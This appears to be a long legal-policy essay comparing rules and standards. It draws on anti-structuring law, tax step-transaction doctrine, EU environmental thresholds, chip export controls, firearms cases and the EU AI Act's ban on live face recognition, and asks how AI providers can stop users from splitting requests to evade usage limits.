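Tax authorities constantly deal with people who search laws for gaps. In *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), the legal scholar David Weisbach uses their experience to argue for backing rules with standards. A simple tax rule treats common transactions about right and some unusual ones badly. These errors would do little damage if the unusual transactions stayed rare, but once planners notice one that the rule taxes too lightly, they rearrange their clients' affairs to fit it. The government can then write a more detailed rule, which creates new boundaries for planners to study, or keep the simple rule and add a standard against abuse.

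Kaplow's comparison needs correcting when people can plan around the law, because how often a case comes up then depends partly on how the law treats it. In the face search example, requests for exactly 20 faces might be rare before the rule and very common afterward.

In *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law*, Levmore notes the "one-way nature" of anti-abuse rules in Weisbach's account. The government can use them against a taxpayer who meets the letter of the law, but a taxpayer whom the letter treats harshly cannot use them to escape it. A state would create the same asymmetry if it backed its 20-face ceiling with a rule against dividing crowd searches. A reviewer could refuse fifteen linked requests, but a detective with 25 possible kidnappers to check could not claim an exemption by arguing that the ceiling was meant for crowds.

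Combining a rule with a standard can cost less than using either alone. Suppose the state spends $450,000 writing both and counts the faces in every request. Reviewers then look closely only at the 10% of requests that arrive in clusters, and 3% of all requests pass both checks and cause harm. Applying the two tests costs $250,000 and the harm comes to $1.2 million, so the total is $1.9 million, compared with $2.35 million for the standard alone. The saving depends on identifying the clustered requests cheaply. If officers learned to space their requests out, reviewers would have to read many more of them.

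### Katz on why loopholes persist

Weisbach treats loopholes as gaps between what a rule covers and what it is for. In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), the legal scholar Leo Katz denies that most loopholes come from such gaps. He compares them to the tricks legislators play with the order of votes.

*The Real Reason for Loopholes* gives the example of a "killer amendment", a change that a majority votes to add to a bill and that then causes the bill to fail. Suppose a legislature has three members. Ann ranks the amended bill first, then the original bill, then no law. Ben ranks the original first, then no law, then the amended bill. Cal ranks no law first, then the amended bill, then the original. Ann and Ben prefer the original bill to no law, so it would pass unamended. But if someone proposes the amendment, Ann and Cal will vote to add it, because they prefer the amended bill to the original.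 Ben and Cal will then vote the amended bill down, because they prefer no law, and nobody will have broken a rule or twisted its words.

Katz argues that a law with several criteria works like a vote among them, so it can be manipulated in the same way. He concludes that lawyers need not feel worse about using loopholes than legislators do about killer amendments. He thinks that when the criteria conflict in this way, the lawmakers may have no single "true" wish for the lawyer to betray.

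Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, model a legal system as a function that takes the options open to a person and returns the legal ones. A person can manipulate the system if adding or removing an option makes a forbidden act legal. Removing options counts only if some legal choice remains. They prove that a system avoids both kinds of manipulation only if it ranks every possible act on one fixed scale and always requires the highest-ranked act available.

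In Katz and Sandroni's example, a man under deadly attack can kill his attacker, escape or be killed. The law forbids him to kill while he can escape but allows it once he cannot, so a man who wants to kill has a reason to block his own exit. Lawmakers can respond by keeping the killing illegal if an escape was ever available, but then he can arrange beforehand to be somewhere with no exit. Katz and Sandroni prove that a law nobody can evade in this way must treat each act as always legal or always illegal, whatever the circumstances, which leaves no room for a self-defense exception. No reasonable legal system does this, because what the law permits depends on people's alternatives.

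Users can get around a limit on AI that has exceptions by creating the conditions for an exception. Suppose a city allows live face recognition only when police have no other way to find a dangerous person in time. A department that cuts its patrols and closes its tip line will qualify more often. The city could ban live face recognition entirely, but then police couldn't use it to find a missing child either.

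The proof shows that some manipulation is always possible, but not that it is easy or common. Katz and Sandroni accept that anti-evasion rules can reduce it, though they find the benefit hard to justify when the law has no single goal. That objection is weaker when someone splits a crowd search into fifteen requests of 20 faces. The requests meet the numerical limit but defeat its purpose, and the state can stop them without ranking all its aims. Katz's argument applies better to limits with many exceptions, where closing one route often means banning something lawmakers wanted to allow.

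### What people lose under a standard

Standards also discourage conduct that nobody meant to stop, which Kennedy lists first among the familiar arguments for rules. In the face search example, officers unsure of what is "unreasonably large" may give up searches that would have found a kidnapper. The standard's $2.15 million advantage comes to $107.50 for each of the 20,000 requests. If the loss from abandoned useful searches, averaged over all the requests, is greater than that, the leaky rule becomes the better choice again. Abandoned searches leave no log, so a state would find this cost harder to estimate than any other in the calculation.

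A vague standard may also fail to deter the people it targets. Kennedy points out that a mild but likely penalty can control behavior better than a severe one that may never come. A department that has split its requests for years without consequences will reasonably ignore the standard, while a cautious department will restrict itself more than the standard requires.

Rules can also help potential victims protect themselves. Kennedy's example is a strict rule that buyers bear the risk of bad goods, which gives them a reason to inspect what they buy. Similarly, if a published rule lets police search recordings but not live video, marchers can know that the police may identify them the next day. A promise of "no harmful surveillance" may reassure them but gives them no information they can use. Marchers can do less than buyers about the risk, though, since many would have to hide their faces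 or stay at home.

Judges may apply the same standard differently. Choi (2019) writes in *The Substantive Canons of Tax Law* that courts have traditionally tested for tax abuse by weighing several factors of a taxpayer's case without regard to the tax statute. Some judges considered the statute anyway, which produced "inconsistency and confusion". Choi wants courts to treat anti-abuse doctrines as presumptions about how to read a statute. For AI limits, this suggests that a standard against splitting should name the limit it protects. "No dividing of requests to exceed the 20-face ceiling" gives reviewers much more guidance than "no abusive use".

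Rules are not always fairer than standards. Kennedy observes that clear rules can widen the gap between people who have lawyers and people who don't, because those with lawyers know exactly how to use the law's loopholes. Limits on AI similarly favor customers with engineers. A large company can build software to divide its requests, while a small one either stays within the limit or pays for a higher tier.

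The remaining objection to standards is fair notice, the principle that people should be able to know what the law forbids before they act. Shiffrin (2010) grants that rules are more precise and transparent, but argues that the opacity of standards is "often a virtue" because it makes citizens think about what they owe one another. An engineer who has to ask whether a product amounts to harmful surveillance may notice problems they would miss by checking a list of banned file types. This is a good reason to use standards for designers and managers, who have time to think. It applies less well to a user who loses an account over a word the provider never explained, or to an agent that sends thousands of requests an hour without anyone considering them.

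### Principles and rules for frontier AI

The same debate also arises in regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare high-level principles, such as a duty to make AI systems safe and secure, with specific rules, such as a duty to test models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. They recommend that governments start mostly with principles, watch closely how developers apply them, and build the expertise to write more rules over time. They reason that the risks change quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are currently best placed to improve those practices.

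Kaplow's calculation supports this order, at least for developers. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the cost of writing a detailed rule would be spread over few cases, and a rule written this year may not fit next year's models. For the limits that providers place on users, the calculation favors rules, because a large provider handles so many requests that it cannot afford even a few cents of human judgment on each. A government could sensibly govern developers mainly by standards while the developers govern their users mainly by rules, with a standard for suspicious cases.

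Lawmakers have since mixed the two forms. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, has a hard trigger and a soft response, in Schlag's terms. Its main duties, as enacted, fall on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they decide much of its content. The act counts computing power used for later fine-tuning toward the model's total, and affiliated companies' revenue toward the developer's, so a developer can't get below either threshold by training in stages or dividing itself into subsidiaries. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from 2025, similarly asks the developers who sign it to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

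Both arrangements leave much of the detail to the companies. Chiang (2025), in *Private Rules and Standards*, points out that most writing on rules and standards concerns public law, whose drafters are supposed to serve the public, while people who draft private documents such as contracts serve themselves. A developer writing its own safety framework has a reason to describe its duties vaguely, since outsiders will then find it hard to show that it broke them. Vague terms for customers also help the developer, because it decides what those terms mean.

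Provider policies already back up rules with standards, as Weisbach recommends. Microsoft's ban on real-time identification supplements its narrower terms with the vaguer "near real-time", and OpenAI's policy on automated actions does the same with "other steps". Wang and colleagues' 2026 advice to regulate uses and consequences does not settle whether to write rules or standards, since a lawmaker can define a use narrowly or broadly.

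A public authority that applies a vague term usually has to give reasons, and a court can overrule it, but an AI provider may not have to explain its decision to customers or face being overruled by a court. The provider could read "near real-time" strictly for a small customer and generously for one that brings in millions of dollars, and outsiders who see only the published policy could not tell.

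## How older laws dealt with people who split transactions

Governments have dealt with split transactions for much longer than AI providers have, and courts and auditors have left a public record of what worked and what it cost. Legal scholars call the general practice regulatory arbitrage. In *Regulatory Arbitrage*, Fleischer (2010) describes it as exploiting "a gap between the economics of a deal and its regulatory treatment". People restructure the deal to lower its regulatory cost while keeping its economic effect much the same.

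Splitting usually exploits a gap within one body of law, where two arrangements have the same result but only one is regulated. Fleischer also describes gaps between legal regimes, such as those of two countries, and gaps over time, when a deal done today gets better treatment than the same deal done next year. Frictions like those Schizer found in tax planning limit the use of all three kinds of gap. For example, a lawyer may refuse to approve the deal, or a bank may worry about its reputation. Someone who has to change the substance of a deal to escape a law has also complied with it to some extent.

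### Cash deposits under $10,000

Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, a figure the Treasury set in 1972. Customers could avoid a report by bringing in the same money in smaller sums. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to "structure" transactions, meaning to divide them to evade the report. A year later the Treasury required banks to add up the cash one person brings in during a business day, including cash others bring in on that person's behalf.

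The crime of structuring depends on the customer's intent, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) addressed how much the customer must know. In October 1988 Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Reno casino, and a week later he returned with $100,000 in cash. The casino told him it would have to report that much cash but could accept a cashier's check for any amount without reporting it. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him around the local banks. The banks had to report large cash payments too, so he bought a check for less than $10,000 at each one.

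Ratzlaf admitted that he knew of the banks' reporting duty and meant to avoid triggering it. He argued that he was guilty only if he also knew that splitting the money was itself a crime. The Court agreed, five to four, because the penalty applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people split cash for many reasons. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars. She also cited an 1873 case about a two-cent tax on checks of $20 or more. A person who owed $20 could write two $10 checks and pay no tax, and the Court had found nothing illegal in that.

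Justice Blackmun replied in dissent that anyone convicted of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, so they cannot claim they had no warning. He thought the majority had made most prosecutions difficult or impossible.

Congress sided with Blackmun within the year. It gave structuring its own penalty clause, now in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, and left out the word "willfully". According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* for juries, prosecutors have had to prove since September 1994 that the defendant meant to evade the report, but not that the defendant knew splitting was illegal. The regulations also avoid creating a new threshold for people to stay under, because they define structuring to cover transactions "in any amount", at one or more banks, on one or more days. FinCEN,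 the Treasury bureau that collects the reports, repeats this definition in its *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

The law against structuring has been hard on people who had done nothing else wrong. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, examined how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized money under this law. The auditors sampled 278 investigations in which they could determine where the money came from, and in 91% of them the source was legal. Many of the owners ran jewelry stores, restaurants or gas stations. Agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits and seized the money before asking the owner about it. In 54 cases the owners had reasonable explanations, but in most of these the auditors found no sign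 that anyone had looked into the explanations. One reason for these seizures was that the Justice Department had encouraged "quick hits", because cases involving drugs or money laundering take longer.

The government has since become less strict. The IRS changed its policy in 2014 and later invited about 1,800 owners of seized money to ask for it back. The U.S. Code now lets the IRS seize structured money only if it came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime. In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks that deposits near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

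The duty to add up deposits has also been burdensome. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors, counted about 167 million reports in the ten years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal. One large bank records who hands over cash from $500 upward, in case that day's later deposits push the total over the threshold. Another described combined reports with more than 750 parties, and investigators told GAO that such reports can be hard to use. The threshold has never risen with inflation. If it had, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer reports in every year since 2014. The Treasury was considering higher thresholds in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

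An AI provider could easily repeat the IRS's mistake. Programmers routinely split long documents because a model accepts only so much text at once. In the provider's logs, this looks much like a publisher splitting a novel to get around a ten-page limit. The provider should therefore ask the customer about a pattern of small requests rather than close the account because of it.

### Tax deals with unnecessary steps

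Evelyn Gregory owned a company that held shares in a second company, and in 1928 she wanted to sell those shares and keep the money. If her company had given her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on them as a dividend. But the law did not tax a transfer that was part of a corporate reorganization. So she set up a new company, had the old one move the shares into it, and received the shares when she dissolved the new company three days later. She sold them for about $133,000 and reported only a capital gain, which was taxed less heavily than a dividend.

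In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the Supreme Court taxed Evelyn Gregory as if she had received a dividend. The Court accepted that people may lower their taxes by any legal means, and it did not hold her wish to save tax against her. Her steps had also followed the wording of the statute. But she lost because the statute was about reorganizing a business, and the company she had created did nothing except receive shares and pass them on to her.

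Courts went on to develop the step transaction doctrine, an anti-avoidance doctrine under which a judge can treat formally separate steps as one transaction. Suppose a law exempts gifts of up to $10,000 a year from one person to another. A father who wants to give his daughter $20,000 gives $10,000 to her and $10,000 to his brother, who later gives her $10,000. Under the doctrine, a judge can treat these steps as a single $20,000 gift from the father to his daughter. Judges have used three tests to decide when the doctrine applies.

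- Under the binding-commitment test, a judge joins the steps if the brother was already legally bound to pay the daughter when he received the money. This is the easiest test to apply and the easiest to escape, since the brothers only have to avoid signing anything.
- Under the end-result test, a judge joins the steps if the brothers planned from the start that the daughter would receive $20,000. This covers an unwritten understanding, but someone has to prove that it existed.
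- Under the interdependence test, a judge joins the steps if the gift to the brother would have been pointless without his gift to the daughter.

The tests can give different answers about the same money:

| What the brother does | Binding commitment | End result | Interdependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the daughter under a signed agreement | Joined | Joined | Joined |
| Pays her the next day under an unwritten understanding | Separate | Joined | Joined |
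| Uses the gift to clear an urgent debt, then pays her from his salary, as the brothers had planned | Separate | Joined | Probably separate |
| Decides by himself, a year later, to help her with her rent | Separate | Separate | Separate |

The father could also give his daughter $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day. That is legal because the law counts gifts by calendar year, and the majority in Ratzlaf's case mentioned it as a form of splitting that nobody objects to. Lawmakers who choose a yearly limit have already decided to treat gifts in different years as separate.

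Of the three tests, interdependence is probably the most useful for AI. Users aren't bound by contract to send further requests, and a provider rarely has evidence of a user's plan. But the provider can ask whether a search for 20 faces from a march makes sense without the 14 similar searches around it. The test works less well for general-purpose steps such as sorting a list of names, which a reviewer would nearly always treat as separate.

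The doctrine's main drawback is uncertainty, since a taxpayer may not know which test a judge will use. Economists have tried to give judges' decisions a firmer basis. *Tax Shelters or Efficient Tax Planning?* (Borek, Frattarelli and Hart, 2014) analyzes deals using the property rights theory of the firm, which holds that ownership matters because the owner decides whatever the contracts leave open. On that theory, a step that looks like paperwork may be real if it changes who controls an asset. Gregory's new company would fail that test because she controlled the shares throughout.

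Congress wrote a related doctrine, economic substance, into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a deal must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving federal income tax. If the deal fails either test, the penalty is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not disclose the relevant facts. An AI provider could similarly treat customers who declare that their requests belong together more leniently than those who disguise the connection.

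### Small projects that add up

Since the 1980s, the European Union has required governments to assess projects likely to harm the environment before allowing them. For some kinds of project, countries may set thresholds to decide which need an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds by size alone: 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation. The European Commission took Ireland to court, arguing that many projects below these sizes could together do great damage. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, decided the case in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999).

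Ireland had already dealt with the simplest form of splitting. Its 70-hectare threshold for forests counted any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But several developers could still plant side by side, each staying under the threshold. In the Burren, a limestone region with rare plants and ancient field systems, a survey had found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares. The average site was a little over four hectares, while the threshold for reclamation was 100, and Ireland had not required an assessment for any of them. No peat project had ever needed one either, although machines had turned small-scale extraction into an industry.

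Ireland replied that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds, and that 250 hectares was a tiny part of the Burren's 30,000. The Court held that the Commission did not need such proof. The wording of the Irish law was at fault because it exempted whole classes of projects even if they were likely to do serious harm together. The Commission did not have to wait for damage to occur, because the EU law was meant to prevent it. A country that used a size threshold also had to make sure that people could not use "the splitting of projects" to defeat the law's aim.

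The Court didn't consider whether the landowners in the Burren had coordinated or wanted to avoid an assessment. Each may simply have wanted better pasture. The Court looked at the combined effect, whereas depositors could be convicted for their purpose even when their money came from legal sources.

The judgment required Ireland to change its thresholds but did not punish any landowner. The Court later applied the same idea to a single project in a 2004 judgment against Spain. It refused to treat a 13-kilometer stretch of a much longer railway line as a separate small project, because governments could otherwise avoid assessing a long line by building it in short sections.

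To assess combined effects, officials have to consider small projects too. Ireland warned that an assessment could cost more than a small peat bog would earn, which would end a rural tradition of cutting turf for fuel. The Court suggested a cheaper method, setting several thresholds based on a project's type and location. A forest on a rare bog would then face a lower limit than one on ordinary farmland. Ireland also examines projects case by case, which Fieldfisher's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) covers in its review of the Irish system.

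The Commission lost on one point because it failed to show that grazing sheep counted as a "project", though it proved that the number of sheep had grown without restraint, which could harm the environment. A law that adds up effects must still define the unit whose effects it adds. For AI, someone would have to decide whether that unit is a request, a conversation, an account or a customer.

### AI chips redesigned to fit under the limit

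Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, which constantly exchange results. When the United States first restricted sales of AI chips to China, in October 2022, it required a license for chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. China could still buy chips as powerful as the A100 if they exchanged data more slowly, so the rule relied on those chips being hard to combine to train a large model.

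Within about a month Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the A100's computing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. It later offered the H800, a similar version of its next chip. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers overcame much of the problem of the slower connection with software that let the chips keep computing while data moved between them.

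In October 2023 the US government dropped the condition on communication speed and began using a chip's total processing performance and its performance density, which is total performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip falls under the main control if its total performance is at least 4,800, or if its total performance is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Without the density test, a buyer could replace one large chip with several small ones.

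Take an invented chip of 800 square millimeters with a total performance of 4,800, which gives a density of 6.

| Design | Performance of each chip | Density | Under the main control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip of 800 mm² | 4,800 | 6 | Yes |
| Three chips of 267 mm² | 1,600 | 6 | Yes |
| Four chips of 200 mm² | 1,200 | 6 | No |

Dividing a chip leaves its density unchanged, so the three smaller chips still need a license. Four smaller chips would not, but the buyer would have to connect four chips for every one it had wanted and would lose some performance. Buyers can still avoid the rule by splitting, but they have to split into smaller pieces, which are harder to join.

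Nvidia then designed around the new numbers. Its H20 had much less computing power, just under 2,400, a lower threshold at which a license was also required, but it had fast memory, which is valuable for running a trained model. In April 2025 the government began requiring licenses for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. The 2023 rule also covered the RTX 4090, a video game graphics card, and Nvidia made a slightly slower version for Chinese gamers. Each limit on a technical property left Nvidia free to improve properties it did not cover.

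TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes another way around the rule. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. This let the company use a chip without owning it, which was possible because the controls had covered only the sale.

In 2026 the government therefore paid more attention to who was behind the purchase or rental. In May it confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a license too, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). A rule that took effect on November 19 goes further. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary,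 *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also extends the license requirement to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

The new rule combines the technical thresholds with a standard, since "significant" has no obvious numerical cutoff. A Chinese lab could respond by renting a little from each of many data centers. Each operator would then see only a small share of the total, as each of Ratzlaf's banks did.

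The controls have been loosened as well as tightened. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which is far above the 2023 thresholds, to approved customers in China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, the head of the export bureau pressed his staff to approve such sales faster. As of late 2026 the thresholds still determine which chips need a license, but the government may grant one for a chip above them.

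The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts still reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Existing providers have until February 17, 2027 to get a license or cut off access, so the eventual cost could be quite different.

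### Bump stocks and gun kits

Two recent Supreme Court cases on firearms show how much a law's reach depends on what its original text describes. US law tightly restricts machine guns, which it defines as weapons that fire more than one shot automatically "by a single function of the trigger". A bump stock lets a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's shoulder. The recoil pushes the trigger away from the finger, and the shooter's forward pressure brings it back, so the rifle fires hundreds of rounds a minute while the finger stays still. After a gunman used bump stocks to kill dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the federal firearms agency classified the devices as machine guns.

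In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Court overturned that decision by six votes to three. The majority found that the trigger resets before each shot, so every shot needs its own function of the trigger. In effect, a bump stock splits a burst of fire into separate shots a fraction of a second apart. Justice Sotomayor's dissent argued that the shooter makes one movement and gets continuous fire, just as with a machine gun. Justice Alito, who voted with the majority, agreed that Congress would probably have seen no important difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock, but he thought the statute's text left the Court no choice and said Congress could change it.

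*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned kits for building guns at home. Licensed dealers in the United States must run background checks, and the guns they sell must carry serial numbers. Some companies sold kits that included an almost finished frame and skipped both requirements, on the theory that a box of parts is not a gun. In 2022 the federal firearms agency issued a rule to cover such kits. The Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the rule as a whole by seven votes to two, but it did not hold that every kit is a firearm.

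The statute here covers weapons that "may readily be converted" to fire a shot. The Court discussed one kit that a beginner had turned into a working pistol in about 21 minutes with ordinary tools. Under the agency's rule, whether a conversion is "readily" possible depends on factors such as the time, skill, equipment and money it takes. This is very close to a legal test of how hard the parts are to join. Parts count as the finished product if they are easy to join, but may not if joining them takes days of skilled work.

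Four justices were in the majority both times, including Justice Gorsuch, who wrote the opinion on kits, so the Court had not simply become more willing to look at the purpose of gun laws. The machine gun law describes a mechanism, and people can build a different mechanism with nearly the same effect. But the law on kits already covered unfinished products, because it describes what a thing can become.

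Both attempts to stretch an old law caused problems. Owners of bump stocks had to destroy or surrender devices that turned out to be legal, and the ban ended after five years. The ruling on kits leaves sellers and hobbyists to guess how much work is enough to keep a kit outside the law. It also concerns parts that a company sells together, so it is harder to apply to a buyer who collects parts from several sellers, unless one of the parts is regulated by itself.

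### Joining steps by intent or by effect

These laws have two different grounds for treating separate steps as one. The law against structuring combines deposits when the customer meant to evade a reporting requirement, while EU environmental law combines projects because of their combined effects. Tax courts use both grounds, sometimes in the same case.

A test of intent spares people who split transactions for innocent reasons, if investigators look for those reasons. It can also apply to a single deposit, before any total builds up. But it cannot deal with strangers whose actions add up by accident, because they have no common plan. And since intent is hard to observe, officials are tempted to infer it from a pattern of deposits, which is how the IRS came to seize money from restaurant owners.

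A test of effect has none of these problems, but it can burden people who have done nothing unusual. Suppose a bog can tolerate 150 hectares of new forest and four landowners each want to plant 60. The first two can plant without an assessment. The third would bring the total to 180 hectares, so he has to pay for one, although his plan is the same as theirs. Similarly, if three customers of an AI provider independently ask for parts of what could become a dangerous design, the provider may refuse the third mainly because of what the first two requested.

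For this reason, the test should depend on the consequences of failing it. A test of effect is fair enough when the person only has to pay for an assessment or apply for a license, which is a nuisance but not an accusation. Prison, seizure of property or the permanent loss of an account should require evidence of intent. An AI provider could hold a set of requests for review because of what they would produce together, and close the account only if it finds that the user was trying to get around a limit.

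Whether a law tests intent or effect also changes how people can try to evade it. Under a test of intent, they can invent other reasons for splitting, as an officer in Detroit might for a search of protesters. Invented reasons don't help under a test of effect, so people have to hide some of the steps or reduce the effect, and reducing the effect is the law's purpose.

### What made the responses work

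| Law | Visible record | One responsible party | Test of effect | Proof of intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | Yes: banks record deposits and check identities | Yes: the customer | No | Yes: a purpose of evading the report |
| Tax | Yes: contracts, tax returns and company records | Yes: the taxpayer | Yes: what the steps achieved | Sometimes: a prior plan or a lack of business purpose |
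| Environmental assessment | Yes: permits and the land itself | Yes: the government that sets the thresholds | Yes: combined harm | No |
| AI chips | Partly: specifications are public, but resale and rental are harder to trace | Partly: the exporter, and now the data center | Yes: computing power | No |
| Gun kits | Yes: the product on sale | Yes: the seller | Yes: how easily the parts become a gun | Not usually |
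| Bump stocks (response failed) | Yes: the product on sale | Yes: the maker or owner | No: the law described a mechanism | No |

A visible record and a responsible party seem to help in every case, but the bump stock ban had both and failed because the agency had no law that let it look past the individual trigger movements. An AI provider, by contrast, writes its own terms and can include a clause on splitting from the start.

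In other respects, AI users are much harder to deal with than depositors or landowners. Banks must check their customers' identities, and the government can collect reports from every bank. An AI user may have accounts with several providers that do not share records, or may run some steps on a downloaded model that no provider monitors. The nearest equivalent is cash that never enters a bank, which the law on structuring does little to address.

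Adding up the steps is also harder with AI. Two deposits of $9,000 make $18,000 and two forests of 60 hectares make 120, regardless of the owners' intent, but ten requests to a language model have no such total. Spera's proof about combined capabilities implies that two harmless outputs may become dangerous together, while a thousand others never do. A provider therefore cannot just set a lower threshold and count requests. A person or another model has to assess what the outputs could be used for.

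The two product cases, chips and gun kits, involve technology, as AI does, but a few companies design the chips and sell the kits, and regulators can examine a product before or soon after it goes on sale. Users of a general-purpose model can divide each task differently, so regulators have no single design to inspect. The chip rules are a better guide to limits on the companies that build AI than to limits on the people who use it.

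Finally, most of these laws worked slowly. Ratzlaf bought his checks in 1988 and learned the outcome of his case in 1994. The Commission first wrote to Ireland about its environmental law in 1989 and won in 1999. Such delays matter less for taxes, because governments can collect the money later with interest. But governments could not restore the limestone in the Burren, and they could not undo the damage if an AI agent split a task, joined the results and caused irreversible harm in an afternoon.

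## Bans on live use: face recognition in public places

The US Treasury set its $10,000 reporting threshold 14 years before Congress outlawed splitting deposits to stay under it. By contrast, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, included a rule meant to prevent splitting from the start. The act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with narrow exceptions, and it counts short delays as live so that police can't avoid the ban by pausing the software for a minute. But it leaves them much freer to identify people from recordings.

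### Five conditions and three exceptions

The ban is in Article 5(1)(h) of the act and has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind courts, list five conditions that must all hold for the ban to apply.

1. The system performs remote biometric identification. Cameras on the ceiling of a metro station can do this. A ticket gate that passengers knowingly step up to does not count, and neither does a passport gate that compares travelers with their own passport photographs.
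2. Someone uses the system. Selling it is legal.
3. The use is in real time.
4. The place is open to the public. A concert hall qualifies even if visitors need a ticket, but a prison, a border checkpoint or a website does not.
5. The purpose is law enforcement, by the police or by someone acting on their behalf. A shop that looks for thieves on its own account is outside the ban.

The ban therefore combines an interface limit on speed with a purpose limit. It applies only if a police force meets every condition, though other rules may still apply when it doesn't. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, calls the ban "narrowly tailored" for this reason.

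Even when all five conditions hold, a country may allow live use for only three purposes. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They may also look for suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in that country, but they may not look for a shoplifter. The Commission gives the example of a kidnapper who is moving a child by car. Police could use live face recognition to search for the child, but would first have to set the area and duration of the search.

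Each of these exceptions applies only in countries that have passed a law adopting it, and police in a country that has adopted none of them may not use live identification at all. Where such a law exists, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

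The exceptions also depend on national criminal law. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), by two legal scholars, points out that the list of crimes includes rape, which EU countries define differently. The same live search by police could therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another.

### The lighter rules for later searches

The act treats identification from recordings as high-risk, a category that is subject to duties but not banned. Article 26(10) adds rules for police who use such identification to search for a suspect or a convicted person.

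| | Live identification | Later identification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Illegal unless a national law adopts an exception | Legal, with duties |
| Crimes for which police may seek a suspect | 16 serious kinds, with a maximum sentence of four years or more | Any crime |
| Approval | Before use, or a request within 24 hours in an emergency | Before use or within 48 hours, with no emergency needed |
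| When police need no approval | Never | When they first identify a possible suspect from facts linked to the crime |
| Reporting to regulators | Each use | Once a year |

According to Verfassungsblog, the two sets of rules are too similar to show that lawmakers took the dangers of live use seriously. But the last exemption from approval makes a large practical difference, because police most often want face recognition to identify an unknown person, and they may not need approval for a first identification from a recording.

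Article 26(10) limits later identification by purpose. Police may not use it in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a real threat of a crime or a particular missing person. Searching a whole day's footage out of curiosity about who walked past would break this rule. The EU relies mainly on an interface limit for live searches and on a purpose limit for later ones. The purpose limit was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it and the other high-risk rules by up to 16 months.

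### How long is a significant delay?

Article 3(42) defines a real-time system as one that captures, compares and identifies "without a significant delay". This includes "limited short delays in order to avoid circumvention". Recital 17, in the act's preamble, adds that nobody should be able to evade the rules by introducing minor delays. The drafters evidently anticipated that police might record a crowd, wait a few minutes and call the search retrospective.

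The act does not specify how many minutes must pass before a search no longer counts as live. In paragraph 310 of its guidelines, the Commission says this must be assessed case by case, but that a delay is generally long enough "at least when the person is likely to have left the place" of filming. A search is live if police scan visitors as they enter a concert, but not if police search the recording after the concert ends because of something that happened there.

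The Commission's test doesn't depend on the speed of the equipment, unlike the 15-minute delay that troubled the New Jersey judges. If visitors stay at a concert for three hours, even police with faster software must wait three hours to be sure their search is not live.

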